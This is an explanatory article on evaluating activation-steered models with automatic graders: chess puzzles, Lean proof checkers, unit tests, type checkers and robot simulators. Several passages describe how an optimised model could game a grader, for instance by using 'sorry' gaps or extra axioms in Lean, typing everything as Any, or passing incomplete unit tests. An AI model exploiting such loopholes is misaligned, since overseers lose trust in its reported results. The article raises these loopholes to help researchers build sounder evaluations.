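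By a rough calculation, even a little harm in ordinary positions would cancel the gain. Suppose that 2% of the positions in a game resemble puzzles and that steering solves 3.9 percentage points more of them. That is one extra success in about 1,300 moves. If steering also caused one equally serious mistake in every 1,250 or so ordinary positions, the network would be no stronger. The 2% is an assumption, but for any plausible figure, the puzzle test does not cover most of the positions in a game.

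### A better puzzle solver that loses games

Miłosz and colleagues' training experiments show how far apart the two grades can be. Most of their networks learned from self-play. As a control, they also fine-tuned the original network for the same 2,000 steps on nothing but puzzle solutions. The table compares it with two of the self-play networks, using 100,000 puzzles that were not in the control's training data:

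| Further training | Puzzles solved | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.85% | – |
| Self-play, with a penalty for dropping the original network's promising moves | 94.72% | +16.6 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play, with a bonus for spreading probability over many moves | 94.90% | −5.8 ± 8.3 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.80% | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

The control made by far the largest tactical gain, solving 68.0% of puzzles rated 2400 or higher, up from 60.0%. But against the original network it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730, a score of 22%, or a deficit of about 220 Elo. The direct match and the tournament rating both show that it had become much weaker.

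Testing on held-out puzzles did not reveal the problem because it still measured only puzzle solving. Miłosz and colleagues blame the mismatch between the positions in the training set and those the network reaches in its own games. With a much larger bonus for spreading probability, a self-play network still solved 83.1% of a smaller set of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original.

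This is a reason for caution about Sandmann and colleagues' result, but it doesn't refute it. Fine-tuning changed the weights of a different Leela network and could adapt them to puzzles in many ways. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector derived from ordinary games. Only the choice of concept, layer and strength depended on puzzles, so there was much less room to specialise in them. But the vector acts in every position, including the many where cautious play is right.

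Better tactics need not reduce playing strength, as the second row of the table shows. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that learning from game results corrects the same override that steering corrects during a run. If so, the benefit may be small, since their best rating gain was 16.6 Elo. They warn that choosing the best of many runs probably inflated that figure.

A direct match between the steered and unsteered networks would show whether steering wins more games in play without search. A thousand games would reveal a loss like the puzzle-trained network's, but detecting a gain of 10 to 20 points would take several thousand. Grading both networks' moves in ordinary positions by centipawn loss would help explain the result by showing whether the vector also makes unsound sacrifices more likely.

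## Proof checkers as graders of steered theorem provers

In theorem proving, the test matches the task more closely than in chess puzzles. The prover's task is to write a proof that a checker accepts, so checking the proof shows whether the prover succeeded on that theorem. The share of theorems proved is harder to interpret because it also depends on how many attempts the prover gets and how it searches.

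### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean is a formal statement, and its proof is usually a list of commands called tactics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes how Lean checks a proof in two stages. Lean first runs each tactic, works out what remains to be proved and records any errors. A small program called the kernel then checks the complete proof against the rules of the logic. Users have to trust only the kernel, because it rejects any invalid proof that a faulty tactic produces.

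Here is a theorem with a three-line proof:

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1   -- because q implies p
```

The first line states that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold, and it names the assumption h. The tactic "constructor" splits the goal into two, q and p. The second half of h proves q, and the first half proves p. If the halves were swapped, Lean would report an error, because a proof of p is not a proof of q. The comment after the dashes is wrong, since q need not imply p, but Lean ignores comments and accepts the proof.

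A grader has to guard against a few loopholes. Lean gives a warning but no error when a proof uses the keyword "sorry" to leave a gap. A file can also declare new axioms, including the theorem it is supposed to prove. The command "#print axioms" lists every assumption behind a proof, including any gaps, so the grader can reject any proof that relies on axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The grader should also compare the proved statement and its definitions with the originals, because a prover that writes the whole file could change them. Most tests also set a time limit (15 seconds in Kim and Yun's experiments), so a valid but slow proof may count as a failure.

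Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. Translating a textbook problem without allowing for these rules may produce a false or trivial statement. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ran its prover on about 82,000 statements that software had translated from ordinary mathematics, and disproved 3,195 of them. It also corrected several translation mistakes in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, before testing on it. For the benchmark *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafted each statement and revised it until Lean accepted its form. A second model and two human experts then checked its meaning.

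Mistranslated statements don't necessarily bias a comparison between a steered and an unsteered prover, because both attempt the same ones. Both usually fail to prove a false statement, and both can prove a trivial one. But if steering made a prover better at exploiting contradictory assumptions, its score would rise without its mathematics improving.

### Steering a prover to explain its steps

Kirtania and Iyer steered three 7-billion-parameter language models: Llemma, InternLM2 and InternLM2.5-StepProver, which Wu and colleagues built. They wanted the models to write a short informal explanation with each formal step.

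Kirtania and Iyer took their examples from the dataset of *Lean-STaR* (2024), which trained a prover to write a thought before each tactic, starting from thoughts written by GPT-4. They sampled 10,000 proof steps and made two prompts from each, one with the informal reasoning and one without. They ran the model on both prompts and kept about 7,400 pairs in which the answers were valid but different steps. The steering vector is the usual difference of average activations, measured at the last token. They chose the layers by using cosine similarity to find where the informal reasoning changed the activations, and added the vector with a strength of 0.8.

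Both prompts in each pair led to a valid step, so the vector encodes a way of writing rather than directly encoding the difference between success and failure. The researchers then use Lean to test whether writing that way helps. This makes the grade more independent of the vector than if they had built the vector from accepted and rejected proofs.

The main results are for the 244 theorems in miniF2F's test set. The last column gives the standard error for separate samples:

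| Prover | No vector | Vector added | Gain in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma | 26.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| InternLM2 | 28.7% | 32.4% | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| StepProver | 48.2% | 66.4% | 18.2 | 4.4 |

On PutnamBench, which contains 657 Lean problems from a difficult university competition, InternLM2 solved four problems with or without the vector, and StepProver went from six to seven. Kirtania and Iyer also tried StepProver on 412 problems in another proof assistant, Coq, where it solved none without the vector and one with it. A single extra proof could easily be luck, though they take it as a sign that the vector captures reasoning that carries over between proof assistants.

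They also compared steering with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the network's weights. Steering did better than LoRA with rank-8 matrices but worse than LoRA with rank-32 matrices, so it was competitive with light training but did not replace it.

### Testing the gains

The gains for Llemma and InternLM2 are both smaller than one standard error, but a paired test could still detect them. InternLM2 proved about nine more theorems with the vector. That gain would be more than two paired standard errors as long as the steered model failed on at most five theorems that it had proved without the vector.

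StepProver's gain is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck, but the two runs may have had different numbers of attempts. The next table combines Wu and colleagues' results for the unsteered prover with steered results from an earlier version of Kirtania and Iyer's paper. Every attempt was limited to 600 search steps. In the runs "with critic", a second model trained to recognise promising partial proofs guided half the attempts.

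| Attempts per theorem | Unsteered search | Unsteered search with critic | Steered search | Steered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3% | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | 50.7% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% | – | – |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.4% |

The steered score of 66.4% in the headline comparison matches the result for 256 attempts, which proved 162 of 244 theorems. The unsteered score of 48.2% is close to what StepProver achieves with one or two attempts. The later version of the paper compares the two scores at the same limit of 600 steps, but that limits the length of each attempt, not the number. Most of the 18-point gain therefore seems to come from extra attempts.

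With 256 attempts on both sides, steering proves one more theorem than the search with the critic, a gain of 0.5 percentage points. If the steered runs did not use a critic, the fairer baseline is 59.4%, and the gain is 7 points. This is only about 1.6 standard errors, treating the two sets of runs as independent samples.

Kirtania and Iyer's separate comparison of layers also points to a small effect. Its steered pass rates range from 49.5% to 51.6%, which is 1.3 to 3.4 points above the 48.2% baseline and far below 66.4%. If they chose the best layer on the test theorems, even the 3.4-point gain is somewhat inflated.

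The same steering vector can also appear to help or harm depending on the search method. Best-first search repeatedly extends the partial proof whose steps the model considered most probable. Ordinary prose is less predictable than Lean code, so explanations lower the average probability and make a promising branch look worse. In the earlier version of the paper, InternLM2 proved 30.3% of the theorems by best-first search without the vector and 26.8% with it. Kirtania and Iyer therefore switched to sampling, in which the model makes several attempts in parallel and replaces any tactic that Lean rejects. With sampling, the steered model proved 32.4%.

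Kirtania and Iyer's figures do not clearly show how many theorems StepProver proved without steering but failed to prove with it. A breakdown of its proofs by length adds up to 128 theorems without steering, although the headline baseline corresponds to about 117. The breakdown gives two totals for the steered prover, 128 and 162. If 162 is the number of theorems that at least one of the two versions proved, steering gained 34 and lost 34, for no net change. If 128 is the number that both versions proved, steering gained 34 and lost none, which would be strong evidence for steering. Kirtania and Iyer write that failures increased along with new proofs and that the vector suits some kinds of theorem better than others, which fits the first reading better. A list of the theorems proved in each run, with equal numbers of attempts, would show which reading is right.

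### Valid proofs with wrong explanations

One of the steered proofs that passed with a wrong explanation solves for i in v = iz, where v, i and z are complex numbers. In a comment, the model proposes cancelling z, although nothing so far has shown that z is nonzero. Kirtania and Iyer call this step premature and circular.

The Coq proof contains a similar mistake. The problem is to write any composite number ab as xy + yz + zx + 1, with x, y and z positive. The model takes x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, which works because xy + y + x + 1 = (x + 1)(y + 1) = ab. The model's comment gives the wrong reason for z = 1, that it is needed "to satisfy symmetry in the expression".

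A higher pass rate therefore would not show that the model had reasoned better in words. The explanations might help because their content is usually right, because they lead the model to break the proof into smaller steps, or because they make its attempts more varied. Replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated proof would help separate these possibilities. If the pass rate did not fall, the content of the explanations would not be the reason they helped.

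The steered and unsteered proofs can also be more alike than they look. In one problem that Kirtania and Iyer discuss, both versions factor x⁴ − 5x² + 6 into (x² − 2)(x² − 3) and then go through the possible values. The steered version splits the cases with the standard lemma that one factor of a zero product must be zero, while the unsteered version proceeds less directly. Kirtania and Iyer consider the steered proof more natural and easier to follow. Lean can't be used to test that judgement because it accepts every valid proof alike.

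In tests on *MathAdv*, Yuan and colleagues found that hints in ordinary language helped general-purpose language models but could make specialised provers worse. All three of Kirtania and Iyer's models had been trained on formal mathematics, so steering them towards informal reasoning could have moved them away from the kind of text they handle best.

### Provers in 2026

These scores come from an earlier stage of automated proving. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) reports that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten long-open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with every argument formalised in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro closed a gap in the theory of convex optimisation that had been open since 1996, and the central part of that proof has since been checked in Lean.

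StepProver's results also depend heavily on the kind of problem. It proved 10.3% of the undergraduate and graduate problems in *MathAdv*, compared with up to 65.9% of those in miniF2F. Kirtania and Iyer's experiment is still a useful example of how to grade a steered prover, but it provides little evidence about steering a current one, because a model that already reasons at length before it writes a proof may gain little from a vector for informal reasoning.

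### Training a vector on the verifier's verdicts

Kirtania and Iyer chose a property that might help and then tested whether it did. A researcher can also use the verifier's results to determine the vector. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* for language models that solve mathematics problems, using Math-Verify instead of Lean. Math-Verify checks the final answer but not the reasoning.

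The vector starts at zero and the network's weights stay fixed. In each round, the model writes 16 answers to each of 128 problems, and the program marks every answer. The training signal for an answer is its advantage:

advantage = its reward − average reward of the 16 answers to that problem

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training then adjusts the vector to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it changes a few thousand numbers per layer instead of the model's billions of weights.

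In 2025, Sinii and colleagues found that vectors trained together at all layers could match the accuracy of a fully retrained model. The 2026 experiments trained a vector at one layer at a time, to make its effect easier to study. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half the accuracy gap between the original model and the fully retrained one, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems.

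That vector is added at the last layer, so it can only make some tokens more or less likely. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with the word "To". When the researchers put "To" at the start of the answer without using the vector, the original model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The model evidently already had much of the skill but often failed to use it after a different opening. This resembles Karvonen's explanation of the chess skill vector, in which steering restored an ability that the context had suppressed.

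The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the last-layer vector made the word "Step" more likely. When the model always chose its most probable token, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector did worse because it acts at every token and so also disturbs later ones.

A vector one layer earlier did more. In the Qwen model it raised the probability of line breaks, Python comment markers, and words that continue a calculation, such as "calculations" instead of "solution". More than half of its gain remained when the researchers added it after the last layer's attention block, so it worked largely through the feed-forward block. They suggest the new words may keep the model from ending its answer too early.

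Some of the benefit of training may come from concentrating the model's probabilities, as in Miłosz and colleagues' chess experiments. There, several single-layer vectors did as well as using vectors at all layers when the model always took the most probable token, but none did when it sampled tokens at random. Reporting results under both conditions would help separate better choices from less random ones.

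How well the vectors worked on related models varied widely. Vectors trained on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model improved its instruction-tuned version 94% as much as that version's own vectors did. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the figure was 55%, and vectors from the mathematics version made the instruction-tuned version perform worse than it did without vectors.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, reached a similar conclusion about accuracy using a different method. They trained whole models on verifiable tasks in mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, then trained vectors to make each original model imitate its retrained version. One fixed vector per layer recovered over 85% of the gain from retraining on most tasks. Fixed vectors worked less well in layers near the output, where the correction had to vary from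 token to token.

They also tested whether only one direction works. On a set of science questions, the first vectors they found gave a small model an accuracy of 67.5%. They then repeatedly searched for new vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the eighth set still reached 62.0%. Sinii and colleagues found that perpendicular vectors at two layers did not match the original, which is compatible with this result because the later vectors here were also somewhat worse. A vector that improves a verifier's grade is therefore one way to produce the improvement, and there may be many others.

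The method also works for images. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) trained only steering vectors in an image generator and got larger gains than reinforcement learning on the network's weights. One of the two rewards came from a program that reads the text in an image, which is close to a verifier, and the other came from a learned model of human preferences.

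### Why the same verifier needs fresh tests

A vector trained on a verifier's verdicts adapts to everything that raises the grade, including the verifier's flaws. For example, if the verifier recognises answers only in a certain format, training could raise the measured accuracy by teaching the model that format, even if the model solved no more problems.

Sinii and colleagues trained on one collection of problems and tested on six other sets, so the vectors could not succeed just by memorising training answers. But new problems do not reveal the marking program's blind spots if the same program marks them. Finding those requires a different kind of test, such as asking for a formal proof or having people read a sample of the reasoning. A simple baseline also helps. Sinii and colleagues learned more about their vector by trying the word "To" on its own than they would have from a higher score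 on a seventh set of problems.

The same caution applies when Lean grades single steps. Kim and Yun used Lean's checks to retrain provers, rewarding both whole proofs and individual tactics. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error earn more than those from the error onwards. Lean confirms that these early tactics are logically sound, but not that they advance the proof, so a prover could earn rewards by proving true but irrelevant facts. The whole-proof grade gives no credit for this, so it is the better final test.

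Kim and Yun tested whole proofs on two benchmarks. With 64 attempts per theorem, the retrained version of one prover, STP-Lean, improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F but went from 19.1% to 19.0% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. Testing on miniF2F alone would have made the benefit look more general than it was.

Rewording is another way to make a fresh test. Experts rewrote 30 of the problems in *MathAdv* so that they looked different but needed the same mathematics. One original describes a triangle by a formula for all weighted averages of its corners, while the reworded version asks for the smallest convex set that contains the corners. Most models solved the originals considerably more often than the reworded versions. If a vector improved results only on the originals, the improvement would probably depend on familiar wording.

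### Type checkers and unit tests

Two more kinds of automatic grader work on computer code. A type checker tests whether a program uses each value consistently, for example by rejecting an attempt to divide a number by text. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) begins its history of activation steering with Lucchetti and Guha's study of how code models predict types, the labels for what kind of value a variable holds.

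A type checker alone is easy to satisfy. Python's `Any` and TypeScript's `any` permit every kind of value, so a vector that made the model use these labels everywhere would remove most type errors without making the predictions more informative. Comparing the predictions with the original programmers' labels would expose the problem.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they check the program's behavior only on those inputs. Suppose the task is to find the median of a list, and the model's program sorts the list and returns the middle element, or the higher of the two middle elements if the length is even. This is correct for lists of odd length, but for 1, 2, 3 and 10 the program returns 3 instead of 2.5. The program still passes if all the tests use lists of odd length.

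Let p be the share of programs that are correct and m the share of incorrect programs that pass anyway. Then

pass rate = p + (1 − p) × m

If half of the programs are correct and 10% of the wrong ones pass anyway, the pass rate is 55%. A steering vector that left the share of correct programs unchanged but caused 20% of the wrong ones to pass would raise the pass rate to 60%. The apparent gain of five points would consist entirely of wrong programs. A proof checker accepts practically no wrong proofs, as long as the formal statement is the intended one.

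Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If the model can't solve a task and each wrong program has a 5% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers can reduce such errors by holding out some tests when they train and select the vector, and by comparing the program with a trusted solution on many random inputs.

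A steering direction can appear helpful under one grader and harmful under another. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that in code generation, the direction derived from reference solutions conflicts with the one that leads to passing tests. A vector that makes programs more like the reference solutions could therefore reduce the number that work. Running a program is a better way to grade it than measuring its similarity to a reference solution, even when the tests are incomplete.

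## Simulators as graders of steered agents and robots

A simulator checks whether an agent met the success condition and records every step it took, whereas a unit test checks only what a program returns. The record helps explain failures. For example, an agent that wanders at random and one that walks straight to the wrong place both score zero, but their recorded steps differ.

### A maze agent with two destinations

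The first agent to be steered in a simulated world was of the second kind. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained for the same paper as the CoinRun agent. The network receives a picture of a maze and moves in one of four directions or stands still. In training, it earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right.

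Mini and colleagues put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path joins any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually overlap at first, then split at a "decision square". In 5,239 such mazes where the cheese was outside the area used in training, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese.

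The "cheese vector" comes from a single pair of inputs:

cheese vector = (activations with the cheese) − (activations for the same maze without it)

The agent stands at the start in both pictures. The activations come from a layer about halfway through the network and consist of 128 grids of 16×16 numbers. To build the "top-right vector", Mini and colleagues edited the maze so that a path led to the extreme top-right square, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one.

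Mini and colleagues tested both vectors in 100 mazes by measuring the probability of the first step from the decision square towards each destination. Subtracting the cheese vector made a step towards the cheese much less likely, but adding it had no effect. Adding the top-right vector made a step towards the corner more likely, but subtracting it did not make one less likely. They present these results as plots and give no average rates. The one-sided effects are a partial control because a vector and its negative are the same size, so a disturbance of that size is not enough on its own to change the agent's choice.

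In an example maze, using both interventions at once made the agent ignore the cheese and head for the top-right corner. The top-right vector often worked in other mazes too. Judging from individual examples, the cheese vector worked in other mazes only when the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position.

This limit suggests that subtracting the cheese vector does not reduce the agent's attraction to cheese in general. It may only cancel the information that there is cheese in a particular place, since it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, though not in every maze. A maze with two pieces of cheese would test this, because an agent that had only lost track of the first piece would still go to the second, while one that no longer sought cheese would ignore both.

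Other experiments suggest that the network records the cheese's location. In 11 of the 128 grids, the activations are high where the cheese lies. Mini and colleagues replaced these grids with ones from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases if the cheese in the other maze was elsewhere, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

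### A changed goal or lost skill?

A probability at one square does not show where the agent ends up. Mini and colleagues also measured the probability of each step along the direct path to a target and took the geometric mean. When they edited all 11 grids to draw the agent to a chosen square, this mean averaged 0.695 in 13×13 mazes. With that probability at every step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 2.6% of the time. But it might still reach the target after a few detours, so a researcher has to count arrivals in complete runs.

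Suppose an experimenter runs an agent in 100 mazes where it can reach either the cheese or the corner, and ends each run when the agent reaches one of them or hits a time limit. The figures below are invented to show the patterns to look for. The last column divides the steps taken by the length of the shortest path to the destination reached.

| Agent | Reached cheese | Reached corner | Reached neither | Relative path length |
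|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 70 | 20 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Steered, changed goal | 15 | 75 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Steered, lost skill | 35 | 15 | 50 | 1.9 |

The agent reaches the cheese less often whether steering changes its goal or damages its skill. If its goal has changed, it goes to the corner instead, and its paths remain short. If its skill is damaged, it often reaches neither destination. Path lengths should be reported alongside failures, because an agent that finishes only the easiest mazes can look efficient.

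Placing the cheese in the corner tests skill separately, since both goals then lead to the same square. The experimenter should also run the unsteered agent in a maze without cheese. That agent already tends to head towards the top right, so if steering increases arrivals there, the vector may only have hidden the cheese from the agent.

### Faster, slower, higher and lower

Robot studies mostly use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to change the movements such a model produces. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron, weighted by the neurons' activations. The team identified the words each vector makes more likely, chose neurons linked to words such as "fast"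 or "slow", and held their activations at a fixed value.

In the simulator LIBERO, a robot arm carries out household tasks such as putting objects in containers. Häon and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA on ten long tasks, with ten runs per task for each setting. On average, the arm moved 27.73% further when they steered with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effects ranged from negligible (0.09 standard deviations) to large (1.42).

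The comparison between "fast" and "slow" does not show whether either differs from normal speed. Häon and colleagues also report how far the arm moved but not how often it completed the task. A faster arm that drops the object would count as successful steering, so the result does not show that steering can change how the arm moves without making it worse at the task.

Their tests on a physical arm, a UR5, had better baselines. They fine-tuned another model, π0-FAST, on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without labelling the variation. They compared steering against three baselines: no intervention, an extra word in the instruction, and an intervention on six randomly chosen neurons. In ten runs per condition, the "low" neurons gave the lowest paths, while the "high" neurons gave paths like the unsteered model's. The extra word had a weaker effect than steering. The random neurons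 made little difference, though a single random set shows little about how much such sets vary.

To test speed, the researchers computed the movements under every condition from the same camera images, but the robot carried out only the unsteered ones. Using the same images removed differences between runs. Steering the "slow" neurons produced smaller planned steps, while steering the "fast" ones again gave results similar to no steering. Because the arm never made the steered movements, the test could not show whether a slower arm would miss its grasp or correct an earlier error.

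In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) later applied the same method to DualVLN, a model that guides a robot through buildings. Over five episodes, activating "left" neurons and suppressing "right" ones increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. These figures also measure how the robot moved, not whether it reached its destination.

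### Replaying another task's movements

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested a much larger intervention in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They recorded a robot model's activations during one task, then gave the model a different scene and instruction and replaced its activations with the recorded ones at every time step. If the recorded activations encode an aim, such as picking up a bowl, the robot might pursue that aim in the new scene, but if they encode a path, it should repeat its old movements.

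They compared the direction of each movement with those from normal runs of A and B. The third column leaves out movements about equally similar to both, and the last column includes them:

| Model | Task B completed | Closer to A, near ties excluded | Closer to A, all movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
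| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | – |

For X-VLA, 60% of the movements were near ties, so the 99.8% figure applies only to the other 40%. The result for GR00T depends heavily on the measure. When Grant and colleagues compared the velocity of the robot's hand instead, only 6.7% of GR00T's runs were closer to A.

In the random-direction control, random vectors of the same size, in the same layers of π0.5, cut success on B from 95% to 30% in one group of tasks and from 92% to 0% in another. But the robot's movements were closer to A in only 45.5% of 200 runs, about what chance would give. Random and recorded activations both look like damage if judged by success alone, but the paths show that only the recorded ones redirected the robot.

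Steering also did damage at strengths too low to redirect the model in most runs. When Grant and colleagues blended the recorded activations with the live ones at a quarter of full strength, π0.5 followed A in only 4 of 35 runs, but its successes on B fell from 34 to 19. At half strength, it followed A in 34 runs.

They repeated the test on a physical UR10e arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl. Injecting activations from the stacking task made the arm stack the blocks in 26 of 26 runs, despite an instruction to move the toy. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 runs. Without injection, the arm never performed the wrong task, and with random vectors it did so once in 48 runs. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and closed on air or whatever lay there.

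Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. But the design makes this result likely in π0.5. They overwrote the activations in the last two layers of the part that generates movements, so the model had little computation left to correct the path using the current camera image. Without the overwriting, the arm went to the object's new position, which shows that the model can use the current scene. The experiment is better evidence of what those late activations contain than of how the robot normally finds an object.

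A second experiment in the same paper tests goals more directly, because it leaves the robot to work out its own movements. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler in scenes that allowed several tasks. They then edited the part of the model that reads the instruction, using the difference between activations for the real instruction and for the filler. The table gives the number of runs in which the robot completed the chosen task:

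| Model | Filler only | With goal edit | With random edit | Real instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12/150 | 113/150 | 6/150 | 139/150 |
| SmolVLA | 0/50 | 26/50 | 0/150 | 46/50 |
| X-VLA | 2/90 | 50/90 | 3/90 | 86/90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3/100 | 93/100 | 10/100 | 91/100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6/30 | 8/30 | 6/30 | 30/30 |

Adding one direction at an early layer was enough to steer π0.5 to the chosen task. The other models needed a different vector at each position in the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT barely responded. Edits taken from other tasks almost never led to the chosen task. Counting how often those edits led to the tasks they came from would complete the test, as counting arrivals at the corner does in the maze.

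This is good evidence that the edit selects a goal in four of the five models, since greater skill alone would not determine which task the robot performs. But the edit came from runs in the same scene, and it was tested without a real instruction, which it may not be able to override.

### Steering a robot towards success

Other researchers leave the instruction unchanged and try to make the robot carry it out more reliably. Lei, Liu and colleagues (*RoboIRS*, 2026) steered π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with backgrounds and object positions that were not in the model's training data. They chose 15 tasks on which the model succeeded between about 10% and 85% of the time.

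For each task, they collected up to ten successful and ten failed runs and trained linear classifiers to predict failure from the activations. The classifier's weights serve as the steering direction v:

h′ = h ± α(|h| / |v|)v

Scaling by |h| makes the push proportional to the activation's length. The researchers tried five strengths for 20 runs each, and tested the opposite sign if performance fell steadily. They then measured success over 150 runs with the best setting.

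Average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. Of the 15 tasks, 12 improved, two got slightly worse and one stayed the same. Four tasks account for two thirds of the total gain. On one of them, putting a bowl on a plate, success rose from 32.7% to 96.7%. With so many runs, luck cannot explain the average gain, but some of the smaller gains on individual tasks are uncertain, such as an increase from 25.3% to 34.0%, which is only about 1.7 standard errors.

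Steering with a random direction gave 44.0%, almost exactly the unsteered rate, though one random direction is a weak control. Steering with the usual difference between the average activations of successful and failed runs gave 62.6%, so the classifier improved little on this simpler method.

Lei and colleagues subtracted the direction on nine tasks and added it on the other six, five of which improved. Those five improvements are puzzling because the direction points towards predicted failure, so subtracting it should be what helps. They suggest that the direction encodes some factor that the robot can have too much or too little of. Whatever the explanation, the vector does not represent success in general, and a user would need labelled runs and a search over settings for each new task.

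In one task, Lei and colleagues had swapped the positions of two objects, and recordings of the runs show that the unsteered robot often picked up butter instead of alphabet soup. The steered robot usually chose the soup, and success rose from 39.3% to 90.0%. In other tasks, the robot chose the right object but grasped it badly. Success rose by an average of 24.9 percentage points in tasks where wrong choices caused most failures, and by 19.1 where imprecise movements did.

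These differences also affected how well a vector transferred between tasks. A vector from one version of the bowl task raised the success rate on another version from 62% to 86%, and the usual fault in both was a poor grasp. The soup vector worsened performance on a second soup task, in which the robot confused the soup with salad dressing instead of butter.

### A recovery test in which success could not fall

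Makowski and colleagues also steered AwareVLN, a navigation model that sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing an action. In simulation, switching from a standard camera to a low fisheye camera like the one on their robot reduced the share of steps with reasoning from 12% to 3%. They built a vector from the difference between activations that led to reasoning and activations that led straight to an action, and added it at the first word of the output.

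On 306 simulated decisions, the vector raised the share that included reasoning to 20% at strength 0.5, 55% at 1, 90% at 2 and 100% at 4. Random vectors left it between 1.6% and 3.0%. This is convincing evidence that the vector induces reasoning, but it does not show that the reasoning helps the robot reach its destination.

The real-world trials measured whether the robot arrived but had no control. In over 40 trials across 8 scenes, the robot started every trial unsteered. Makowski and colleagues switched on the steering vector if an operator saw the robot commit to a wrong turn or get stuck in a loop. They report success rates of 37.2% without steering and 74.4% with it, and recovery from 59.3% of failures. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials in which the robot succeeded 16 times without steering and recovered from 16 of the 27 failures.

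Steering could not lower the success rate under this procedure, because the 16 early successes counted for both conditions. Some of the 27 failures might have ended well if the robot had continued without steering, or if the operator had disturbed it in some other way. If eight had recovered without the vector, the success rate would have been 24 out of 43, or 56%.

To test whether steering improves navigation overall, the experimenters would randomly assign each trial to steering or no steering before it starts, using the same scenes, instructions and time limit for both. The comparison would then capture any harm from steering as well as any benefit. If the true rates were 37% and 74%, about 24 independent trials per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trials in the same building are not fully independent, so the number needed would be somewhat higher.

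To test whether steering rescues a lost robot, an experimenter would wait until the operator declares a failure, then choose at random between the steering vector, a random vector of equal size and no change. Neither the operator nor the person scoring the result should know which was chosen. Distinguishing a 59% recovery rate from a 30% one would take about 42 failures per condition.

### How simulators mislead

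A success condition usually describes the final state, not how the robot reached it. If the task is to put a can of soup in a basket, the run passes even if the arm knocked over a bottle or crushed the can on the way. A steering vector that made the arm move faster could therefore raise the success rate while causing more damage. Recording collisions, contact forces and the movement of other objects would reveal this damage, as long as the experimenter thinks to record them beforehand.

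Time limits can produce the opposite error. Suppose a task normally takes 200 steps and the simulator stops at 300. A vector that cut the arm's speed by 40% would raise the time needed to 333 steps, and every run would fail even though the arm could still do the task. Letting some runs continue past the limit would distinguish slow robots from incapable ones.

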